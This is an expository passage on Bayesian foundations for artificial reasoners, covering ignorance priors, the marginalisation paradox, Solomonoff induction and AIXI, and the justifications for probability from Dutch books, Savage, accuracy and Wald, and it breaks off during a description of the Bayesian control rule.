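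The answer still depends on the limits. With a lower limit of 1 millimetre the probability is 0.90, and with no lower limit the density integrates to infinity near 0. Knowing that no side exceeds 1 metre is also knowledge about scale, so the symmetry is not exact. Jaynes accepted that no earthly problem stays the same if its scale changes from that of an atom to that of a galaxy, and he wanted the symmetry to hold only over the range where the robot is ignorant.

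### Bertrand's chord

The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is long enough if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. Choosing the chord's distance from the centre uniformly gives 1/2, choosing its midpoint uniformly over the disc gives 1/4, and fixing one end and choosing the direction uniformly gives 1/3.

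Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has one answer, because it doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, and so the answer must not depend on them. If rotation and scale don't affect the robot's probability density for the chord's midpoint, that density must be proportional to r^(q−2) at distance r from the centre, for some constant q, and a long chord then has probability (1/2)^q. Jaynes then pictured long straws falling on a floor. Moving the circle under the straws should not change the distribution of chords, which requires q = 1 and gives a probability of 1/2. He threw real straws, and the results fitted. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) he argued that this distribution is by far the most likely one to observe, because it requires the least "skill".

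Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives the other two answers from the same symmetries. Suppose someone throws darts, each with a pivoting straw attached, and turns each straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. Moving the circle leaves the darts where they are, so their density must be uniform over the floor. This requires q = 2 and gives 1/4. To get 1/3, an experimenter walks from the centre to the edge in the direction a spinner points, then spins again to choose the chord's direction. The result should not depend on which way the experimenter faces for either spin.

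Drory concludes that the symmetries have no definite mathematical form until someone specifies how the chords arise. The straw experiment therefore confirms the calculation only for chords produced by throwing straws. A robot often knows how its data arise and can use the symmetries of that process, but its prior then expresses that knowledge instead of complete ignorance.

### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

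The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys offered a rule in 1946 that needs no judgement about symmetry. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a value of θ from its neighbours:

- I(θ) = the expected value of (d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²
- Jeffreys prior: π(θ) proportional to √I(θ)

Replacing θ with another parameter φ multiplies √I by |dθ/dφ|. A probability density changes by the same factor, so the rule gives equivalent priors whichever parameter is used.

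For an unknown chance of success θ, however, Jeffreys's rule disagrees with two other proposals for representing ignorance. One is the uniform density of Bayes and Laplace. The other is Jaynes's, which he derived by imagining a population whose opinions conflict so thoroughly that new evidence changes individuals' opinions but not their overall distribution.

| Prior | Density proportional to | Probability of a second success after one success |
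|---|---|---|
| Bayes and Laplace | 1 | 2/3 |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 3/4 |
| Jaynes | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | 1, as a limit |

Jaynes defended his prior with the example of an unlabelled chemical. If one sample dissolves in water, a chemist infers at once that all of it will. It would be absurd to infer from one toss of a coin that every toss will land the same way. Jaynes replied that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, since Jaynes's prior becomes the uniform one after one success and one failure. So a designer using the "ignorance" prior must first know whether the problem is more like the chemical or the coin.

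Jeffreys's rule also depends on the planned experiment. Suppose a robot tosses a coin once and gets heads. If it had planned a single toss, the rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the next toss is heads. If it had planned to toss until the first head, the Fisher information is different, so the probability is 2/3. The coin and the data are the same in both cases, and the plan carries no information about the coin.

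The statistician José Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979. A reference prior maximises the expected relative entropy between the posterior (the distribution after the data) and the prior, as the number of repetitions of the experiment grows without limit. In this sense, it lets the data influence the posterior as much as possible. With one well-behaved parameter, it is the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, the statistician must say which matter most. Wallstrom (2007) notes in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that the prior may also depend on the quantity to be estimated. An agent that used a different reference prior for each question would not have a single coherent set of beliefs.

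### Priors that do not sum to one

Many ignorance priors are improper, meaning their total is infinite. Examples include a uniform density over all locations and 1/λ over all positive rates. Statisticians often use such priors in Bayes' rule anyway, because the posterior usually has a finite total. In 1973, Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a problem this can cause, now known as the marginalisation paradox.

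*Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) works through a short case that Stone and Dawid had published a year earlier. Suppose an engineer runs an old and a new component until they fail. The old one fails at a constant rate θφ and lasts x hours, and the new one fails at rate φ and lasts y hours. The engineer wants to know θ, the ratio of the two rates. A colleague sees only z = y/x, whose distribution does not depend on φ. If π(θ) is the prior for θ, their posteriors are:

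- Colleague: proportional to π(θ) × θ/(θ + z)²
- Engineer, with a uniform prior for φ: proportional to π(θ) × θ/(θ + z)³

The engineer's posterior also depends only on z, so the separate lifetimes appear to add no information beyond their ratio. But the engineer and the colleague reach different posteriors. If θ is equally likely a priori to be 1 or 3 and z = 1, the colleague gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.57 and the engineer gives it 0.73.

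Dawid, Stone and Zidek blamed improper priors for the marginalization paradox, since they had proved that it cannot arise with proper ones. Podobnik and Živko had derived improper factors for location and scale parameters from the desiderata themselves, and they pointed out that this diagnosis would be a serious problem for the programme of Cox and Jaynes.

Jaynes replied in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that the engineer uses prior information about φ that the colleague ignores. With a proper prior for φ, the engineer's answer generally depends on the separate lifetimes as well as their ratio, so the engineer and the colleague need not agree. With the prior 1/φ, they do agree, and Jaynes took this as further evidence that 1/φ represents complete ignorance of a scale.

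A proper prior close to the engineer's makes the disagreement easier to understand. Let φ be uniform from 0 to 1,000 failures per hour, and suppose that both components last one hour. The engineer still gives θ = 1 a probability of about 0.73. Under this prior, the new component had only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting an hour. Such long lifetimes are evidence for low failure rates, and so for the smaller value of θ, but the colleague cannot see the lifetimes. So far this supports Jaynes. But raising the upper bound of 1,000 makes lifetimes of an hour less probable, and in the limit the engineer's formula is right only for data the engineer was almost certain not to see.

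Wallstrom traces the dispute to two ways of taking this limit. Jeffreys and Jaynes held the data fixed while the prior spread out. Stone required the limiting posterior to be a good approximation on average over the data that each proper prior makes probable. Wallstrom shows that Stone's definition removes the paradox, but it works for few problems beyond simple ones about location and scale, so Wallstrom still regards the paradox as a serious challenge to objective priors. In an earlier paper, *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, he judged that Jaynes was right to blame careless handling of infinities but did not entirely succeed in explaining the disagreement. Dawid, Stone and Zidek did not concede, and *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* cites their 1996 defence against Jaynes's chapter.

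A program can avoid the paradox by using proper priors with explicit limits. Its designer should then check whether the answers change when the limits move, because a proper prior with extremely wide limits can behave much like an improper one.

### The subjectivist answer

De Finetti and Savage denied that there has to be one right prior. On their view, a prior expresses a person's opinion, and people with the same information may reasonably differ as long as each is coherent. The cube factory is then no paradox, because someone whose prior is uniform over length has a different opinion from someone whose prior is uniform over volume.

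Subjectivists can also use Jaynes's argument that later evidence corrects the starting probability. Suppose one person has a uniform prior for a chance of success, and another has the prior they would have after updating the uniform one on 49 successes and 49 failures, which is concentrated near 1/2. After 8 successes in 10 trials, their probabilities for the next success are 0.75 and 0.53. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, they are 0.80 and 0.77. But evidence cannot make two people agree if one gives probability 0 to something the other thinks possible, as with the two robots that disagree about whether the sun will always rise.

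A machine has no opinions until a designer supplies them, so the subjectivist answer leaves the choice of prior entirely to the designer. The designer can ask experts or use data from similar cases. Even Jaynes, who wanted to keep personal opinions out of statistics, thought an engineer's judgement of a machine's reliability deserved weight if it rested on calculations of stress and wear. For important decisions, the designer can also run the agent with several defensible priors and check whether its actions change.

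*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* offers a way to write such choices down. The designer adds hidden possibilities to the premise, such as "k of the 100 equally detailed ways a day can go are sunny" for each k from 0 to 100. Counting all cases equally then lets the agent learn. After nine sunny days, it assigns a probability of about 10/11, instead of 1/2, to the tenth being sunny. The prior follows logically from the premise, but the designer had to choose the hidden possibilities.

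### Solomonoff's universal prior

A general-purpose agent can't rely on a designer to supply a prior for every subject. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one prior for all of them. It applies to any data that one can write as a sequence of bits. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

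- M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

Each program counts once, at the point where its output first includes all of x. Every extra bit in a program halves its weight, so simple explanations start with more probability than complicated ones. "The sun rises every day" corresponds to a very short program that prints 1 forever, so it gets a positive probability, whereas a uniform prior over the frequency of sunrises gives it zero.

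An equivalent definition, up to a constant factor, starts from hypotheses. Let ν be any hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and K(ν) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The universal mixture ξ adds up all these hypotheses with weights 2^(−K(ν)). Since a sum is at least as large as any of its terms, every hypothesis μ in the mixture satisfies

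- ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every sequence x

This property, called dominance, limits how many mistakes the agent can make. Suppose the true sequence is deterministic, a program of K bits generates it, and the agent always predicts the more probable next bit. Whenever the agent is wrong, the bit that occurred had probability at most 1/2, so ξ of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance means ξ can never fall below 2^(−K), so the agent makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

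For a random source μ, the same inequality limits the relative entropy between μ and ξ to K(μ) × ln 2. The expected squared errors in the probabilities for the next bit then add up to at most half that limit. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total over an infinite sequence is under 347, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

These results depend on the machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. By the invariance theorem, if a program of c bits lets one machine simulate another, descriptions on the first machine are at most c bits longer than on the second. For prediction, a different machine therefore adds at most about c to the limit on mistakes. This limit is of little use if c is 1,000 and the agent has seen only 50 bits, because the prior weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of 2^1,000. Like the uniform prior for cubes, the universal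 prior depends on the choice of description, although here the effect on prediction is bounded.

No program can compute M exactly. That would require determining which programs will eventually print x, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that have printed x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but in general there is no way to compute how close it is.

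### AIXI and the choice of machine

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action in 2000. His agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen, weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length, and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though only as a definition, because it isn't computable.

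For an agent that acts, a bad choice of machine can do permanent damage, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Rewards in their model are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. They start with any computable policy π (a rule for choosing actions), such as "do nothing", and any small number ε. They then define an environment called ν:

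- While the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ.
- If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it reward 0 forever.

The new prior is ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It is still a universal prior, because every hypothesis keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so those observations don't change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from π leads to permanent zero reward, so departing is worth less than 0.01 even if every other environment gave the maximum reward. The agent sticks to π as long as it expects following π to be worth more than 0.01.

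Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, an agent with such a prior is rewarded for predicting bits but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. The machine behind the prior is not very different from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, it needs an extra program of only about 7 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs a longer program to imitate the dogmatic one, because that program must also describe π, but the description is short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

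In Solomonoff's setting, the agent sees the next bit whatever it predicts, so every mistake provides evidence against a bad prior. AIXI, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI comes to predict the value of its own policy correctly, and this is true even for the dogmatic agent. But those predictions don't show how much reward other policies would have earned.

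Leike and Hutter also undermine earlier claims for AIXI's optimality. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there are environments that give it high reward and other policies low reward. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages reward over environments with universal weights, but only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

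The failure can be avoided in some settings. If an agent values the distant future enough and can always recover from its mistakes, Bayesian learning can lead it to the best policy. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds extra exploration, and its average performance approaches the best available from its situation, whatever the machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard inside a trap, where even the best available policy earns almost nothing.

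### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All the learning guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI require the true environment to have positive weight in the prior, an assumption called realizability. No computable agent can both give positive weight to every computable environment and learn to predict them all. For any program that predicts the next bit, a slightly longer program can run it and output the opposite bit, so the first program is wrong about every bit. Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because it is not computable.

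An artificial reasoner is also smaller than the environment it has to model. A household robot's environment includes the people in the house, other machines and the robot's own circuits. To have a fully accurate hypothesis, the robot would have to represent all of that in hardware that makes up a small part of the house. It must therefore use simplified hypotheses, all of which will be false in some respect.

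Bayes' rule can still be applied when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true one, but the results can mislead. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts with equal odds on each. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it favours 0.4 by about 800 to 1, and further tosses make it more certain.

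If the hypotheses are instead 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth, the agent never settles on either one. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between heads and tails is ordinary and gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The agent is then practically certain of one false hypothesis, and with enough more tosses it will become just as certain of the other.

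Even without realizability, the logarithmic loss of a Bayesian mixture on any sequence exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in the mixture by at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of ν. The agent therefore predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is false. This guarantee doesn't extend to choosing actions, because a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen may be badly wrong about an action the agent has never tried.

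AIXI has its own version of the problem, since an environment that contains another AIXI is not among the hypotheses it considers (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than those hypotheses because it does not draw its actions from its own beliefs. The paper studies "joint AIXI", a variant that applies the universal prior to actions and observations together, so the agent has to predict itself as well as its surroundings. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this obvious idea would fail, and the paper finds results both for and against it.

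In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein described a class of environments that can contain the very agents reasoning about them. Their construction uses a hypothetical device that may answer at random when a question depends on the device's own answer. No program can implement the device exactly, so a computable agent still has to work with hypotheses that are all false. Infra-Bayesian agents address this by using sets of distributions, which allow hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

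## From consistent beliefs to an agent that learns and acts

AIXI revises its beliefs as observations arrive and chooses its actions according to the reward it expects. Cox's requirements concern only how plausibilities given different information fit together, so a machine could satisfy them without ever learning or acting. Deriving an agent that learns and acts from the theorem therefore takes further premises. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed several arguments that would supply them, and most of these arguments also lead to the rules of probability without Cox's theorem.

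### The step from one belief to the next

Conditionalisation needs a premise beyond the product rule. Ian Hacking called this premise the dynamic assumption in his 1967 paper. Suppose a robot gives B a probability of 0.5, and A given B a probability of 0.8. Overnight it learns B, and in the morning it gives A a probability of 0.6 instead of the 0.8 that conditionalisation requires. Its beliefs still obeyed the sum and product rules on both days.

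Jaynes would probably have replied that his robot cannot behave like this, because its plausibilities are a fixed function of its information. His demand for equal plausibilities in equal states of knowledge supports this answer if it applies to the same robot at different times, not only to different robots. But that adds an assumption, since none of R1 to R5 mentions time. Jaynes's answer also differs slightly from conditionalisation. If the robot loses the file that recorded B, it returns to its old probability for A under Jaynes's answer, whereas conditionalisation has no rule for forgetting.

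In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys) explains that conditionalisation is correct if the new probability of B is 1 and learning B has not changed the probability of A given B. The ordinary rules of probability then require the new probability of A to equal the old probability of A given B. The robot above broke the second condition, because its probability of A given B fell from 0.8 to 0.6. People break it too, sometimes for good reasons. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, observes that new information often prompts people to notice consequences of their views that they had missed.

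Howson also describes a case where conditionalising is impossible. Someone is certain of A but suspects that a brain lesion will make them doubt it tomorrow. Let B be "tomorrow my probability for A will be 0.7". Since the person is certain of A now, their probability for A given B is 1, so conditionalising on B would require them to stay certain of A tomorrow. But if B is true, their probability for A tomorrow is 0.7. Howson therefore limits conditionalisation to evidence that does not concern the reasoner's own future beliefs. A machine that expects a memory fault faces the same problem.

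### Evidence that is not certain

Conditionalisation also assumes that the agent becomes certain of something. Jeffrey's rule drops this assumption. If experience changes the probability of B to some new value P′(B), the new probability of A is

- P′(A) = P(A|B) × P′(B) + P(A|not B) × P′(not B)

In the earlier medical example, the probability of disease is about 6% after a positive test and about 0.06% after a negative one. Suppose poor light leaves a nurse only 80% sure that the test strip is positive. Jeffrey's rule then gives the patient a 4.8% chance of disease. Like conditionalisation, the rule is correct only if the probabilities given B and given "not B" stay the same, a condition Howson finds plausible but not compelling.

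Jaynes dismissed Jeffrey's rule as ad hoc. A robot with a camera can usually manage without it by conditioning on the exact pixel values it received, but it then needs to know how probable such an image is for each kind of strip. Jeffrey's rule doesn't require those probabilities, but the robot still needs to know how the 80% was obtained. Only 15.8% of tests in the example are positive. If an image classifier reports 80% after training on equal numbers of positive and negative strips, the 80% amounts to 4-to-1 evidence for a positive strip and still has to be combined with the 15.8%. The strip is then positive with probability 0.43, and the chance of disease is 2.6%.

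### Beliefs without goals or penalties

*An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) lists the steps of Jaynes's procedure for making decisions. The robot enumerates the possible states of nature, assigns them maximum-entropy priors, and updates these by Bayes' theorem. It then enumerates its possible decisions, takes a loss function that expresses what its users want, and makes the decision with the smallest expected loss. Cox's theorem supports the use of Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't provide the loss function or a reason to average losses.

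The loss function can reverse a decision without any change in belief. With the earlier figures for replacing a pump (a gain of £200 if it is faulty, a loss of £100 if it is not), replacement pays on average once the probability of a fault exceeds 1/3. If a needless replacement loses £300 instead, the threshold rises to 0.6. Two engineers who both think a fault has probability 0.5 should therefore act differently if one stands to lose £100 and the other £300.

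Cox's theorem also doesn't show that a reasoner who breaks its requirements will be worse off. For example, someone who rates a conjunction as plausible as its least plausible part (the minimum rule) breaks one of the requirements, but the theorem doesn't show that they will lose anything by doing so.

### Dutch books

De Finetti's betting argument shows that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent considers £0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and £0.50 a fair price for one that pays £1 if A is false. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses £0.10. If its prices had totalled less than £1, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it instead. Only prices that obey the probability axioms are safe from every such combination of bets. The product rule follows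 in the same way from conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition fails.

The argument needs no density, continuity or conjunction function, so it applies to Halpern's agent with its twelve worlds. The agent's price for world 10 differs slightly from the price implied by its other beliefs, so a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit of δ/19 pounds on each £1 ticket, which is less than 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ pounds. The agent is therefore incoherent, but its loss is negligible. Betting losses can measure how far beliefs are from probabilities, whereas Cox's theorem provides no such measure.

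One of the two main premises is that each proposition has a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell. Howson admits that this is almost certainly false outside narrow betting situations, and Walley's agent, which has separate buying and selling prices, violates it. The other premise is that bets that are fair individually remain fair when combined. This can fail if the agent's need for money depends on how much it has already lost.

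A common objection is that an agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Howson answers that the bets only reveal a conflict among the agent's opinions. If a set of prices guarantees a loss, the prices cannot all be fair, whether or not anyone trades at them. Howson thus treats the argument as one about consistency, like Cox's, and gives up the claim that incoherence costs money.

David Lewis devised a similar argument for conditionalisation, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Take the robot that gives B a probability of 0.5 and A given B a probability of 0.8, but plans to move to 0.6 if it learns B. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers it three bets:

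1. It pays £0.80 for a ticket worth £1 if A is true, with a refund if B is false.
2. It pays £0.10 for a ticket worth £0.20 if B is true.
3. If B turns out true, it sells back the ticket on A for £0.60, its new fair price.

If B is false, the robot loses the £0.10 it paid for the ticket on B. If B is true, it gains £0.10 on that ticket but loses £0.20 by buying the ticket on A at £0.80 and selling it at £0.60, so it still loses £0.10 overall.

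This works only if the robot has an updating rule that someone else can know in advance. Howson, following the philosopher David Christensen, also denies that the loss reveals an inconsistency, because it combines prices that the robot considers fair at different times. Those prices can differ without contradiction, just as someone can believe A today and "not A" tomorrow. The sensible response for the person who expects a brain lesion is to refuse bets whose outcome depends on tomorrow's prices.

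The objection is right about consistency, but the argument still gives designers a practical reason to make agents conditionalise. Anyone with a copy of a program's code can read its updating rule and work out its future prices. An agent that trades repeatedly should therefore conditionalise, unless it has a specific reason to distrust its later beliefs and a way to limit its trades.

### Savage's axioms

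In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities and goals together. He started with an agent's preferences among acts, where an act has some consequence in each possible state of the world. Five of his seven postulates do most of the work:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two acts, allowing ties, and its rankings never run in a circle.
- Sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act it prefers.
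- Stable tastes: it ranks consequences in the same way whatever the state.
- Stable bets: which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- Small events: if it prefers one act to another, it can divide the states so finely that changing the consequence of either act within any one part does not reverse the preference.

An agent counts as thinking A more probable than B if it would rather win a prize when A happens than win the same prize when B happens. The small-events postulate allows the possibilities to be divided as finely as needed to measure that probability, for example by the results of a long series of coin tosses. Together, the seven postulates imply that the agent acts as if it had a probability distribution and a utility function and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. They also imply that the probability distribution is unique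 and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The small-events postulate has the same role as R4 in Cox's theorem, and no finite set of states can satisfy it. The ordering postulate extends R1 to acts, so people who reject universal comparability reject it too. The theorem also covers only preferences at one time, so it does not determine whether an agent that learns B will adopt the preferences it previously had conditional on B.

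The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the sure-thing principle in 1953 with an example like this one, in which someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

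Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them certain of a million, but prefer D to C. The choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and those tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Anyone who obeys the principle and prefers A must therefore prefer C. Savage made the popular choices when he first met the problem, then changed his mind after setting it out in a table. People who stick with the popular choices do not accept that certainty has no value of its own, and the axioms alone give them no reason to accept it.

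The postulate of stable tastes matters most to someone who infers an agent's beliefs from its choices. A farmer who would rather win £100 if the harvest fails than if it succeeds may think failure is more likely, or may need money more in a bad year. A designer who specifies a machine's probabilities and utilities separately doesn't have this problem.

### Accuracy

Some philosophers wanted a penalty for incoherence that did not involve money or preferences. In 1998 James Joyce argued that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate. One measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth values, which are 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The agent that assigned 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "not A" scores 0.41 if A is true and 0.61 if it is false. If it had assigned 0.55 and 0.45, it would have scored 0.405 and 0.605,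 which is better in both cases. For every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set scores better whichever propositions are true, and no coherent set can be improved on in this way.

This result depends on how distance is measured. With absolute instead of squared distances, the agent scores 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false. For any pair of numbers between 0 and 1, the two scores add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases and the argument fails. The argument's defenders reply that absolute distance is a bad measure because it encourages exaggeration. Someone whose probability for A is 0.6 expects the best score by reporting 1. They require a "proper" score, under which every coherent agent expects its own probabilities to do best. This requirement makes sense for paying forecasters, but as a premise about rational belief it already favours probabilities.

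In 1982, the statistician Dennis Lindley considered a wider class of scores and found that sensible reports must be probabilities or some transformation of them. This conclusion resembles Cox's, and it permits the robot that reports the squares of probabilities.

Accuracy also supports conditionalisation. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, under a proper score, an agent expects its beliefs to be most accurate if it plans to conditionalise. If the robot learns B and moves its belief in A to 0.8, its expected squared error is 0.16, while moving to 0.6 gives 0.20. The calculation uses the robot's old beliefs, so a critic can again ask why those beliefs should guide the robot later. This objection is weaker for a machine, because the designer chooses the updating rule before the evidence arrives and has only the expectations available at that time.

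### Wald's complete classes

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules without assuming any prior. A decision rule specifies an action for each possible observation, and its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. A rule is inadmissible if another rule has no greater risk in any state and lower risk in at least one.

Suppose that either the motor or the pump of a machine has failed, and there is no further evidence. Replacing the right part costs nothing extra, replacing the wrong one costs 10, and replacing both costs 4. The risks if the motor failed and if the pump failed are (0, 10) for replacing the motor, (10, 0) for replacing the pump and (4, 4) for replacing both. Tossing a coin to choose one part has risks (5, 5). Replacing both has a lower risk in either case, so tossing a coin is inadmissible and is not the best choice under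 any prior. Replacing both is best if the probability that the motor failed is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Wald proved that, with finitely many states and acts, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. If there are observations, the rule does what an agent with that prior would do after conditionalising on them. With infinitely many states, the theorem must also include limits of such rules, and rules based on improper priors can be inadmissible. For example, Charles Stein showed in 1956 that the estimate based on a uniform prior is inadmissible under total squared error for three or more unrelated means of normally distributed data.

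This argument suits engineers because it concerns only what a system does. A program can be admissible without storing any probabilities. But Wald assumed that the probabilities of the data in each state are known, and his theorem permits any prior. For example, always replacing the motor is admissible, because no other policy does better when the motor has failed. The same weakness appears on a larger scale in Leike and Hutter's result that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

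The arguments compare with Cox's as follows:

| Argument | Main assumptions | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | R1 to R5, including density | Beliefs are rescaled probabilities | Time, goals, penalties |
| Dutch book | One fair price per bet; fair bets stay fair together | Beliefs are probabilities | Agents with two prices |
| Lewis and Teller | The same, plus a known updating rule | Conditionalisation | Reasons to distrust later beliefs |
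| Savage | Complete ranking, sure-thing principle, small events | Probability, utility and expected utility | Change over time |
| Accuracy | A proper score | Probabilities; conditionalisation as a plan | Practical goals |
| Wald | Known losses and chances of data | Admissible rules match Bayesian ones | Actual beliefs |

### Davis's critique

None of these arguments determines a prior, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks this makes them nearly irrelevant to the design of AI systems. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepts the premises for the sake of argument but objects that the conclusion guarantees only that some probabilistic model exists. A model of k propositions can need 2ᵏ − 1 numbers and is usable only if many of the propositions are independent, which the theorems give no reason to expect.

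He gives the example of a job test with ten questions and a pass mark of five. Of those who pass, 90% get an offer, and of those who fail, 90% are rejected. Alice's program predicts an offer for everyone who scores at least five, and is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a Bayesian network with 1,024 numbers, which needs about a million past cases to train. Cox's theorem supports Bob's model, but Alice's program is more useful.

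Davis's main example has two similar tasks. In one, people who know little about the Catholic Church see photographs of priests, all men, and judge how likely it is that all 400,000 priests are male. In the other, they see photographs of Brazilian babies, all boys, and judge whether every baby born in Brazil last year was male.

For the priests, a reasonable model gives probability 0.1 to "all are male", 0.1 to "all are female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs of men, the probability that all priests are male is 0.6. Without the extra weight on "all male" and "all female", it would be 0.0025 even after 1,000 photographs. For the babies, a reasonable model treats each birth as an independent toss of a fair coin. Each photograph then reveals the sex of one baby and nothing about the others, so it remains practically impossible that all the babies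 are male until the viewer has seen nearly all of them.

Both models obey the probability axioms. Using either one for the wrong task would be absurd, and Davis considers it far more irrational than judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Maximum entropy over the sexes of individuals doesn't help choose the right model, because it gives the coin-toss model for priests as well as babies.

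Even very odd answers can be coherent. Davis imagines someone whose probability for "all priests are male" is 0.1 at first, 0.9 after one or two photographs, and 0.1 again after three. These probabilities are coherent if the person believes experimenters usually show no photographs when the claim is false and exactly two when it is true.

A Bayesian can put both models into a mixture and use the data to choose between them. Davis finds this unsatisfying, because the agent that knows least then needs the most complicated model, with largely arbitrary weights. Data on other professions and on births in other countries would make the weights less arbitrary, since they would show that professions often have lopsided sex ratios and births do not. But the designer must still decide which groups count as similar, which coherence does not determine.

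Davis allows the theorems a modest role. If a designer has a well-grounded probabilistic model, the standard rules of probability will generally do better than other ways of combining its numbers. If another method works better in practice, the model probably contains a mistake worth finding.

### Learning from one's own actions

An agent has to decide what its own actions are evidence of. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a program has learned from demonstrations by people who usually knew where the prize was and chose the right box 90% of the time. The program now picks the left box with no idea where the prize is. If it treats this choice like another demonstration, it becomes 90% sure that the prize is on the left. If it picks left three times before opening a box and counts each pick as a separate demonstration, its odds rise to 729 to 1, although its picks gave it no information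 about where the prize is.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses a problem of this type and calls the error self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the agent's action as an intervention, written do(A) in the theory of causation. An intervention sets A from outside, which cuts the link between A and its usual causes, so the probability that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5. The agent still treats what it sees when it opens the box as ordinary evidence, so it can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

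Both calculations obey Cox's rules, but they differ over what the agent has learned. An informed person's choice of the left box is evidence about the prize, while the agent's own random choice is not. A designer who models the origin of each choice correctly can get the right answer by conditioning alone. The agent can go wrong when one model covers both its own actions and those of demonstrators without distinguishing them. Most of control theory avoids this problem because the agent is not part of its own probabilistic model.

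The Bayesian control rule builds this distinction into an agent. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) starts with a set of "modes", each of which combines a hypothesis about the environment with a policy suited to it. At each step the agent does two things:

1. It weights each mode by its prior probability times the probability that the mode gave to each past observation, given the actions before it. The probabilities of the agent's own actions are left out.
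2. It chooses its next action at random, with the average of the probabilities that the modes assign to each action, using those weights.

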